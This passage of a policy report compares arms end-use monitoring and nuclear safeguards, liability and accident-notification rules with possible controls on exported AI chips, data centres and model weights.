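The Pentagon monitors government-to-government transfers through a programme called Golden Sentry. Military staff at US embassies do most of the work.

Routine monitoring covers nearly every item, but it is light. At least once a quarter, embassy staff must record that they have observed some American equipment, usually while visiting a base for another reason. This can still reveal problems. GAO describes an official who noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the army had given them to a unit the United States had not authorised.

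Enhanced monitoring covers items that contain sensitive technology or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night vision devices. It normally begins before delivery, when American inspectors certify the site where the buyer will store the items. The military enters each serial number in a central database. Embassy staff count the items within 90 days of delivery and at least once a year after that, and check the site's security. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. The buyer must also report when it fires, loses or destroys an item.

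DSCA also sends its own teams to check both the embassy's work and the buyer's. Ninety days before a visit, it gives the embassy a list of the items it wants to see, and the embassy arranges access with the local military. The inspectors can establish whether a missile is still in its container, but they are unlikely to catch an army misusing a truck, since the army knows when they are coming. DSCA's director can order a separate check if intelligence or other reports suggest a violation.

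The buyer pays part of the cost of monitoring. DSCA charges the cost of storage inspections to the sale, and the buyer must pay for any extra controls the United States requires, such as keeping an item in American custody. The buyer can sometimes use American aid to pay for these controls.

### Blue Lantern

The State Department runs a programme called Blue Lantern for weapons that companies sell under licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* provision makes all such exports subject to the programme, but officials check only a few hundred cases a year.

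Officials can check before granting a licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. The early checks resemble cloud companies' know-your-customer checks, because officials want to know whether the foreign company exists, placed the order and is reliable. They use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which applications to examine.

In fiscal year 2025 the State Department opened more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27% of them "unfavorable", down from more than one-third the previous year. These percentages are a poor measure of compliance across all arms exports, because officials choose cases partly on whether they already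 look suspicious.

The most common reason for an unfavourable result was that someone refused to cooperate (55 cases, up from 32). In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the foreign party or considered it unreliable. They could not confirm the order or the delivery in 20 cases, or that the foreign party existed in nine. Five cases involved poor storage, and misuse by an approved buyer was not among these leading causes.

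The State Department mostly responded by refusing licence applications or returning them without action, removing companies from applications, and adding information to the watch list. It also referred some cases for enforcement. Most of these steps work best before shipment. After delivery, they can stop a buyer from getting more weapons, but they do not recover weapons the buyer already has.

### Counting weapons in wartime

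Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 severely disrupted the enhanced inventories. The US embassy in Kyiv closed, and American staff could not count weapons inside the country for months. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely tracked equipment sent to Ukraine, or 59%. Nobody had counted these weapons on time, but they were not necessarily missing. The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted them.

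The causes were mostly practical. The United States had too few staff in Ukraine and at the logistics hubs in a neighbouring country, and security rules limited where they could travel. The Pentagon had no procedure for doing these checks in a war zone until December 2022. It also lacked good controls on the accuracy of its database.

By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12% of the items, worth about $200 million, even though the total value of tracked equipment had grown to $2.6 billion. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes much of this decline to quarterly inventories by the Ukrainian military. In a war zone, the Pentagon can accept a buyer's count if the buyer agrees to a written procedure. Ukrainian soldiers could use barcode scanners to record items, and American staff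 compared their reports with the database.

Part of the improvement came from better bookkeeping, as American staff took items off the overdue list when Ukraine reported that it had fired, lost or destroyed them. Ukrainian forces had not recorded the serial numbers of the Javelins and Stingers they fired in 2022 and 2023, so the auditors could only conclude that many of the uncounted missiles had probably been used in combat.

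Comparing successive reports also exposed errors. Ukraine had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, but its own later inventory, for the last quarter of 2023, showed them as still on hand. Such errors matter because a missile recorded as destroyed would be easy to steal, since nobody would search for it. Self-reporting was useful here mainly because someone checked one report against another.

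Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were harder to track. The database had no inventory information for 30% of the closely tracked items that allies had passed on. The State Department had approved these transfers, but it had no agreement with the Pentagon to tell the embassy staff in either country about them, so the people responsible for counting the weapons sometimes did not know they were coming.

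By June 2026, US European Command said the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the equipment sent to Ukraine, according to Legis1. This is somewhat reassuring, although late inventories would have made diversion harder to spot. The United States had by then committed more than $68.2 billion in weapons and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). Only a small part of this was closely tracked, and most was subject only to routine monitoring.

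The Pentagon had similar trouble in Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the closely tracked items there, down from 69% before the war. Dayton Daily News describes the 44% as a share of the items available for inspection, so weapons that inspectors could not reach may not fully explain the gap. The inspector general partly blamed a staff shortage.

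### Misuse by the rightful owner

In Guatemala, the problem was how the government used equipment it still had. The Pentagon had donated jeeps to task forces meant to fight trafficking near the country's borders. In August 2018, security forces drove some of the jeeps, armed with machine guns, to the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission and past the US embassy. The same day, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the commission's mandate. Even a perfect inventory would not have revealed this misuse, because Guatemala had not lost or sold the jeeps.

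GAO examined this and other allegations in a 2022 review of equipment in Central America. It concluded that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect whether recipients used equipment for unauthorised purposes, even though section 40A covers use as well as transfer and security. GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance about use and plan how to fix any weaknesses. Almost two years later, Pentagon officials said they were working with the State Department on a study.

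Other rules address misuse more directly. The best known are the Leahy laws, two provisions that bar the State Department and the Pentagon from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if credible information shows that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. Assistance can resume if the foreign government takes adequate steps to deal with the abuse. Officials therefore have to check the record of the particular battalion or police unit as well as the country's general reputation. The ban applies whether or not the unit used American equipment.

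The main limitation of the Leahy laws is that they apply only to assistance, so they do not cover weapons a government buys with its own money. They also would not cover an AI package sold commercially to a foreign interior ministry, even if the unit that planned to use it had a documented history of torture.

In 2023 the State Department introduced the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance to handle reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials first determine what happened and whether an American weapon was involved. They then assess the consequences for US policy, including whether the buyer may have broken its agreement. Finally, they decide what to report and how to respond. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the department had received nearly 500 reports about Israel's conduct in Gaza and that none had reached the final stage.

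The State Department's 2023 guidance is an internal policy, so an administration can stop using it without a vote in Congress. In February 2025, President Trump rescinded a related Biden policy that had required recipients to give written assurances that they would respect international humanitarian law. In September 2025, GAO still described the 2023 guidance as the department's process, but that description does not show how often officials were using it.

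The law also requires the State Department to report promptly to Congress when it learns that a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials told GAO that they usually do not consider a report until they have confirmed a violation. By February 2025, a Pentagon database contained 158 possible violations. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, none of which concerned a government's own misuse. One involved poor security, and in the other two an armed group hostile to the United States was operating American vehicles.

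Many of the 158 incidents may have been minor, such as a storage door with the wrong lock. But the State Department often could not show that it had investigated the serious ones either. One official did not remember an alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, although the case had been open for five years. Another had not investigated how an adversary obtained an American anti-tank missile, though the database listed the case as closed. The department's manual did not assign the investigations to any office. Some embassy staff were reluctant to report poorly secured night vision devices because they feared damaging relations with the host government.

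Some promises were also too vague to enforce. In one of the 12 cases that GAO studied in detail, officials suspected a country was using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. They decided this use was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined what the aircraft was for. The embassy was told to clarify the terms.

### How rarely sales stop

A country can lose its eligibility for further American weapons if the President or Congress finds that it has committed a substantial violation. For sales, the President can keep the country eligible by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a resolution finding a violation.

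Suspensions are rare. GAO found one recent case in which the State Department responded to a transfer violation by pausing aid and redirecting millions of dollars. But the United States approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the 12 countries in GAO's sample while it was still investigating them. An open investigation does not prove that a buyer did anything wrong, and stopping every sale until it ended would be a severe response to a minor complaint. However, officials could not produce any record of findings or action for 10 of the 12 cases, so whoever approved the next sale may have known nothing about those cases.

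Congress has never blocked a proposed arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. It did impose an embargo on Turkey in 1975, after Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus, but the United States lifted it in 1978 even though Turkey had not withdrawn. Turkey was a NATO member on the Soviet border and had closed American bases in response to the embargo. The case helps explain why governments hesitate to punish important customers.

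### The F-35

Sellers keep considerable influence over some weapons without inspecting anything. The F-35, a fighter jet made by the American company Lockheed Martin, depends on regular software updates and spare parts. Before a mission, it loads data files that help it recognise enemy radars and other threats. Most foreign owners get these files from laboratories at a US Air Force base in Florida, some of which they help to staff. Spare parts come from a shared international pool that the United States manages.

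If the United States stopped supporting a country's F-35s, the jets could still take off the next day. They would gradually get worse at recognising new threats, and more would be grounded as parts wore out. In March 2025, when some European politicians worried about a remote off-switch, the Pentagon office that runs the programme said the jet had none. The need for support gives the United States much of the power that an off-switch would, but it takes effect slowly, which leaves time to negotiate.

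This power may not change the buyer's behaviour. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, which American officials feared could help Russia study the jet. Turkey lost the planes it had ordered but kept the Russian system. Buyers with enough influence can also negotiate more independence. Israel, for instance, can install some of its own software on its F-35s and does more of its own maintenance.

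Shared supplies can also make it hard to cut off one customer. In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel because of the risk that Israel would use the items to violate humanitarian law in Gaza. It largely exempted F-35 parts, arguing that it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole international fleet. A British court rejected a challenge to this exemption in 2025. Anthropic had the same problem with its June 2026 shutdown.

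### What would work for AI

The arms rules on consent would fit chips and installed models fairly well. An exporting state could require its written approval before a buyer resells the chips, moves them to another site, copies the weights for another organisation or changes what the system is for. US export rules already require a licence for some retransfers. Arms rules add that a government should vouch for a private recipient, so if a company such as G42 or QAI wanted to pass chips to a subsidiary, its government would have to give binding assurances as well. Experience in Ukraine suggests that whoever approves a transfer should also have to notify the people who monitor the equipment.

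Certifying a data centre before delivery would also make sense. Inspectors could check the locks, the separation of networks and the protection of the weights, and the vendor would not install anything until the operator had fixed any problems they found. Inventories should be easier than in Ukraine, because AI chips sit in racks at a few known sites and are not destroyed by use.

An inspector would not even need to scan every chip. Suppose that 1% of the 35,000 chips at a site were missing. Each randomly chosen serial number would have a 99% chance of belonging to a chip that was still there, so the chance of missing the problem in a sample of 300 would be:

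0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap if the operator could not predict the sample or move chips between sites during the visit. At a disconnected military site, the operator might have to do the count itself, but the exporting state could still compare successive reports and visit occasionally.

The arms system's failures with misuse also offer lessons. An AI contract should name the forbidden uses, such as tracking journalists without a court order, so that nobody can later claim the terms were unclear. It should give the exporting state or an independent investigator the right to check credible complaints, and specify who must investigate them. A rule like the Leahy laws, if it covered commercial sales, could stop a vendor from serving a police unit with a record of torture. A vendor that runs the cloud region could enforce this by refusing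 the unit an account, although another part of the ministry might share its login with the unit.

Serial numbers are much less useful for models than for chips, because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original file, and the copy can be copied again. An inspector can discover a stolen missile by finding its container empty, but an inventory of a data centre could confirm only that the authorised copy of the weights is still there, not how many others exist. To detect copying, the operator would have to log access to the weights and watch for large transfers out of the site.

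Like location checks, serial numbers do not identify remote users. A missile usually has to leave storage to do harm, and it can be used only once, but a model can search millions of phone records without any hardware leaving the building. Account records and user requests might reveal this misuse, but a foreign police force is likely to guard them more closely than it would guard missiles.

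## Nuclear supply: safeguards, accident reporting and liability

Arms exporters mostly check on their own customers, but countries that export nuclear reactors and fuel leave much of the checking to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own inspectors. Nuclear law also has separate rules for accidents, which set out who must warn neighbouring countries and who pays for the damage. Governments wrote many of these rules only after something had gone wrong.

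### India's 1974 test

In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreement with Canada included only minimal safeguards (accounting and inspections) to verify this. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, this left India wide scope to make plutonium for explosives from the reactor's used fuel.

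CIRUS started up in 1960 and produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in May 1974, according to the Nuclear Museum. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term for explosions used in engineering work such as digging canals. Canada had learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device, and in 1971 its prime minister warned India that Canada would treat any explosion as a breach of their agreement. India never accepted this reading, and the agreement did not settle whether such explosions were allowed. American officials later had the same problem with foreign military aircraft whose permitted uses nobody had written down.

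Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not stop the reactor, which ran until 2010.

The test came four years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect. Under the treaty, every member except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. O'Mahoney finds that the test spurred on the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada, and that Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified it within the next two years. In 1975, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for their exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1978, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?* The group then held no regular meetings until 1991. It now has 48 member states, including the United States, Russia and China.

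### What suppliers now require

The Group keeps a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel and other nuclear equipment whose export is subject to its conditions. Under the 2016 text of its guidelines, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the importing government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device before the exporting state approves a sale. The promise covers every such device, whatever its stated purpose, so India's argument would no longer work.

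The importing state must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, including material it gets from other countries or makes itself. If that arrangement ends, the state must still accept safeguards on the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should agree on another way to verify peaceful use. If the importing state refuses to do this, it should let the supplier take the items back. AI exporters have published nothing similar for customers that stop cooperating with monitoring.

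The guidelines make the importing government responsible for guarding the site, but both governments agree on the level of protection beforehand. The same arrangement would suit data centres.

If the importing state passes an item on, the new recipient must give the same promises. Transferring the most sensitive items, such as equipment for enriching uranium, also requires the original supplier's consent. These conditions also apply to trigger-list items that the buyer later makes with the supplied technology. The US conditions on selling H200 chips to China similarly cover models that the buyer trains on the chips.

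The Group's guidelines are not binding, and its members can make exceptions. In 2008, after the United States urged them to, they exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear material.

American law makes many of these conditions binding. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have a "123 agreement" with the importing state before it can export a reactor or its fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that an agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it, since each export still needs a licence. The act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) lists nine conditions for these agreements, some of which go further than the Group's.

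| Subject | Nuclear Suppliers Group | US 123 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Any nuclear explosive | Any nuclear explosive, research on one, or any other military purpose |
| Retransfer | Same promises from the new recipient; supplier's consent for sensitive items | US consent for nuclear material, reactors and the plutonium they produce |
| Processing of fuel | Mutual agreement where appropriate | US approval before the buyer enriches or reprocesses it |
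| Right of return | If safeguards become impossible and the buyer refuses another method | If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement |

A 123 agreement can expire while the reactor is still running. The importing state must therefore guarantee safeguards on the supplied items for as long as it holds them, even if the rest of the agreement ends. This guarantee avoids the kind of dispute that arose over Tarapur, an American-built plant in India. When the agreement covering Tarapur expired in 1993, the United States and India disagreed about which duties survived, and India negotiated new safeguards for the plant with the IAEA. G42's position is less clear than Tarapur's was, because the July 2026 rule let G42 receive chips without a licence and did not specify what obligations it would have afterwards.

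The right of return is harder to use, because a reactor that has run for ten years is too radioactive to simply ship home. The right mainly gives the United States a legal basis for demanding fuel back and ending further supply. Chips would be much easier to collect. A buyer could also return a drive holding a model's weights, but the exporting state would still have to find out whether the buyer had kept a copy.

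### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia, which is already buying American AI chips, will soon be a test of how firmly the United States holds to the conditions it sets on nuclear exports. The two countries' energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls it the legal foundation for a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership".

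President Trump sent the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and the President can veto that resolution. In *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, Zengerle (2026) reported on 1 December that the Senate would vote within days. The resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the 30-year agreement to enter into force later in December, though the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make it difficult to carry out.

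Most of the dispute concerns inspections. The United States normally expects its partners to adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. A 2019 law allows an exception if the President first reports to Congress on how the deal would serve national security, and the administration sent that report in November 2025. It negotiated a separate safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the Additional Protocol.

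That agreement lets inspectors visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on site. In a November 2026 brief against the deal, the Arms Control Association says the agreement does not ensure access to undeclared sites. The agreement also does not cover Saudi laboratories that hold no nuclear material, where engineers could still develop the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

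The agreement could also lead to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia. After a two-year joint study, the governments could agree to enrich uranium to 5%, which suits ordinary reactor fuel, and, after a second study, to 20%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90% enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did (Congressional Research Service, 2026), although official Saudi policy limits the programme to peaceful purposes.

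Supporters argue that Russia or China might otherwise supply enrichment technology with fewer conditions. Supporters of the American AI Exports Program make much the same argument about Chinese AI. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far, even though both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own.

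Even this disputed deal went through more public review than the chip sales to Saudi Arabia. Congress received the text and a public assessment of the proliferation risks, and had at least 90 days to object, although two side letters remain secret. The Commerce Department did not publish the security conditions for Humain's chips.

### How safeguards work

Under IAEA safeguards, the importing state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each plant that handles it works. Saudi Arabia's agreement with the IAEA covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful nuclear activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives.

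The plant's operator keeps accounts of all material that enters or leaves, and the government reports them to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send some samples to a laboratory. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. If a container's seal is broken, inspectors measure that container again, because the break alone does not prove theft.

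When a government secretly takes material for a weapon, the agency calls it "diversion". In the terms used for AI exports, this is misuse, because the government was entitled to hold the material. Nuclear inspectors therefore check how the rightful owner uses what it bought, which American weapons inspectors rarely manage to do. Nuclear inspectors can do this because a government cannot build a bomb without moving plutonium or enriched uranium from somewhere. If all the material is still in its declared place and form, the government has not used it for a weapon.

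Inspectors look for missing material by calculating a material balance. They take the amount at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what is there at the end. For example, a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium might start the year with 120 kg, receive 300 kg, ship out 310 kg and finish with 107 kg:

120 + 300 − 310 − 107 = 3 kg unaccounted for

The IAEA compares such figures with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a first bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The missing 3 kg is well below that and may not be missing at all, because no scale or laboratory test is perfectly accurate. If each of the four figures has a typical error of 0.5%, independent of the others, the typical error in the balance is:

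√(0.6² + 1.5² + 1.55² + 0.535²) ≈ 2.3 kg

A gap of 3 kg is therefore unremarkable. The inspectors might investigate any gap above 3.8 kg, which measurement error alone would produce about one time in twenty. If someone had taken 8 kg, the inspectors would have about a 97% chance of seeing a gap above 3.8 kg.

The method is much less effective at a large plant. With ten times as much plutonium and equally accurate instruments, the typical error would be 23 kg and the threshold for an investigation would be 38 kg. The chance of noticing a missing 8 kg would fall to about 10%. Inspectors at large plants therefore calculate balances more often and rely more on cameras, seals and their own instruments inside the plant.

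Even a perfect balance would not reveal material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. It lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, request access to undeclared sites and, with the agency's approval, test air, water and soil over a wide area. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states have ratified an additional protocol.

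The Saudi dispute is therefore relevant to AI, because G42's planned live view would show American officials the chips G42 has declared. If a government copied a model from a monitored data centre to a second one it had built with other chips, officials watching only the first site would see nothing wrong.

### Who acts on a violation

The IAEA's inspectors can report a violation, but they cannot seize material or close a plant. Their findings go to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can order the government to correct the violation, suspend the agency's help and report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

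Exporting states can act without waiting for the UN. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, members should consult each other quickly when one suspects a violation, and each should consider suspending its supplies in the meantime. They also agree not to undercut any measures another supplier may take. AI vendors have no such agreement, so a police force that one company cuts off for tracking journalists could go to a competitor.

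Inspectors can find signs of a violation without being able to stop a weapons programme, as North Korea shows. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's laboratory analysed samples and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have explained the difference, and in 1993 the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

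The inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before North Korea's test. The main problem was that other governments could not agree on a response that would change the country's behaviour. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with any buyer that already had the chips and weights it needed.

### Accidents

Separate treaties cover accidents, because a reactor can cause severe harm without anyone misusing it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, gives prime responsibility for safety to the plant's licence holder, usually the operator. The government must set up a regulator that is separate from anyone promoting nuclear power, and the regulator must make sure the licence holder meets its responsibility.

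The licence holder has to understand a nuclear plant well enough to run it safely, whoever supplied the parts. An operator therefore cannot excuse a badly maintained pump by pointing out that a foreign company designed it. The American AI Exports Program has no equivalent rule, since its anchor members are only points of contact.

The rule on warning other countries came out of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant raised the alarm after finding radioactive material on their shoes. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

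The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The government must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then keep supplying information that could help them limit the harm, such as the weather and the likely path of the radiation. The convention covers accidents at military reactors but not those involving nuclear weapons, which governments may report voluntarily.

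The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and the government of the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it could affect other countries. The convention works partly because a neighbouring country's instruments will probably detect a serious release, so a government gains little by not reporting one.

A similar duty would fit some AI incidents. The importing state could have to warn other governments at once if someone stole the weights of a powerful model from a data centre in the Gulf, or if a faulty system there began attacking computers elsewhere. Other countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident, but the operator might be the only party that knew about a theft of weights. The importing state could therefore pass on a warning only if the operator had a duty to report to it.

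Early warning to governments also does little to spread technical lessons between plants, and the American nuclear industry learned in 1979 how important it is to share them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water but noticed in time. An engineer at the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send clearer instructions to its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979. That month, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

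After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to share reports of equipment failures and near misses. Operators around the world formed a similar association after Chernobyl. These bodies could be a better example for AI vendors than the 1986 convention, because most faults in a shared model will never cause an international emergency. If a hospital in Brazil discovers that a model gives dangerous drug doses, the vendor should tell every other hospital that uses it, even though governments don't need urgent notice.

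### Who pays after an accident

Nuclear law generally makes the operator alone liable for the damage that an accident does to other people, an arrangement called channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator has to pay even if it did nothing wrong, and a victim cannot sue the company that made a faulty part. In return, most countries cap the operator's liability. The operator must also have insurance or other financial cover.

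Victims do not have to work out which of several hundred suppliers caused the accident, and one faulty part cannot bankrupt its supplier. Insurers can put all their capacity behind a single policy. The operator can usually recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose.

Channeling liability to the operator gives suppliers less financial reason to be careful. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the operator, TEPCO, owed trillions of yen in compensation and survived only with help from the Japanese state. A Tokyo court dismissed a lawsuit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, because Japanese law places liability on the operator.

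India tried to make suppliers share the cost. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Many Indians regarded the $470 million settlement as far too small. When Parliament wrote a nuclear liability law in 2010, it kept the operator's duty to pay victims but let the operator claim money back from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident.

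India's law capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, about $325 million at the time, and later rules limited what the operator could recover from a supplier to that amount or the value of the contract, whichever was smaller. Suppliers worried more about a separate section that seemed to leave them open to ordinary lawsuits with no such limit. India set up an insurance pool in 2015 to reassure them, but the big American and French projects remained stalled.

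As the Arms Control Association points out, no American company has sold India a reactor since the two countries completed their nuclear deal in 2008. The liability law probably explains only part of this. Westinghouse, one of the two main American candidates, went bankrupt in 2017, its reactors were expensive, and local people opposed several of the proposed sites. Russia's state company, which can accept a risk that would frighten private shareholders, kept building reactors at Kudankulam in southern India throughout.

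In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law. The new act opens nuclear power to private companies and removes the operator's special right to recover money for defective equipment. An operator can still recover from a supplier if their contract expressly allows it or if someone meant to cause the damage. The cap on the operator's liability now depends on the size of the reactor and reaches 30 billion rupees for the largest. Reactor sales take years to negotiate, so it is too early to tell whether the change will bring suppliers back.

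India's experience suggests that AI vendors would more strongly resist liability they could not calculate or insure than a fixed and limited share. It does not show that they would refuse all liability. A reactor maker might sell India six units in twenty years, while an AI company could spread the cost of insurance over thousands of customers.

Full channelling would also work badly for many AI packages. It is fair to make a nuclear operator pay because the operator controls the reactor, but the operator of a local data centre that uses a vendor-hosted model cannot inspect or fix the model. If a faulty update led a hospital to give patients the wrong drugs, channelling would make the local operator liable and protect the only company that could have prevented the harm. If the operator belonged to a government that had used the system against its own citizens, the victims would have to sue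 that government, probably in its own courts.

### Akkuyu

Russia's Akkuyu project on Turkey's Mediterranean coast is the nuclear project most like a full-stack AI export. Under a 2010 agreement between the two governments, a company controlled by Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, builds, owns and operates four reactors totaling 4,800 megawatts. Rosatom raises the money, supplies the fuel and has trained Turkish engineers at Russian universities. It must always keep at least 51% of the company. Turkey provides the site and has agreed to buy a large part of the electricity for 15 years at a fixed price of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

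Russia does nearly everything, but it does not hold all the legal duties. The Rosatom company holds the licence, so it has prime responsibility for safety and must pay first after an accident. Turkey's nuclear regulator issues the licences and can inspect or stop the plant. The Turkish government must warn other countries of an accident. Turkey has adopted the Additional Protocol, and IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material.

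This is a good model for a cloud region that an American or Chinese vendor runs abroad. The vendor would be the licensed operator, with a local company that people could sue and insurance to cover their claims. The importing state would have its own regulator with the power to suspend the service. Nobody would have to work out which member of a consortium was responsible.

The model depends on a regulator that can stand up to the vendor. Turkey had never had a nuclear power plant, and it created its present regulator only in 2018, after construction had begun. A regulator in that position has to learn about the reactor largely from the company it supervises. It would also find it hard to order a shutdown, because its government needs the electricity and cannot easily find another operator. A small country that ran its health service and tax office on one foreign cloud would have the same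 difficulty.

The vendor's government also has influence. Russia could stop supplying fuel, but a reactor can normally run for a year or more between refuellings, so Turkey would have time to negotiate. The United States cut off Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026 with no such delay.

Other countries can interfere too. In 2024 Turkey's energy minister said the German company Siemens Energy had held back electrical equipment for the plant, and Rosatom ordered replacements from China. Turkey had chosen one vendor for the whole package, but that vendor still depended on companies in countries in conflict with Russia.

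### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors cannot use a material balance to account for model weights because weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, and someone with access could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about seven minutes. The operator could slow a thief by limiting the connection's speed, but nobody could confirm afterwards how many copies existed.

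Engineers replace parts of a reactor over its lifetime, and regulators have to approve changes that affect safety, but the reactor's function is still to produce heat. An update to an AI model can give it new abilities overnight. A regulator that tested a customer service model in March might find in April that it could break into computer networks. Approval would therefore have to apply to a particular version of the model, with new tests after any major change, while still letting the vendor install urgent security fixes immediately.

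Nuclear inspectors also have a much clearer rule to enforce, and they can do so without knowing who uses the electricity or reading anyone's messages. An AI inspector would have to read the requests sent to the system to tell whether a police force was tracking a murderer or a journalist. Governments that accept cameras above their fuel ponds may still refuse to let inspectors read those requests.

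Those who find the comparison useful, including proponents of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, reply that inspectors can count chips even if they cannot count model weights. Large clusters are scarce and visible. NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. A site as large as Stargate UAE needs power lines and cooling equipment that would be hard to hide.

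A balance for chips would also be more exact than one for plutonium, because chips can be counted without measurement error. If a site received 35,000 chips and could prove that it had scrapped 400, inspectors should find 34,600, and a gap of even one chip would need an explanation.

This reply is convincing for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips working closely together for weeks. It is much weaker for finished models, because a cluster at the US rental threshold could run dozens of copies of a large model and still fit inside an ordinary data centre. Developers also keep getting the same performance from fewer chips, so an agency would have to keep lowering its equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, and each reduction would add small sites to inspect.

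## Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit: misuse of a cloud service

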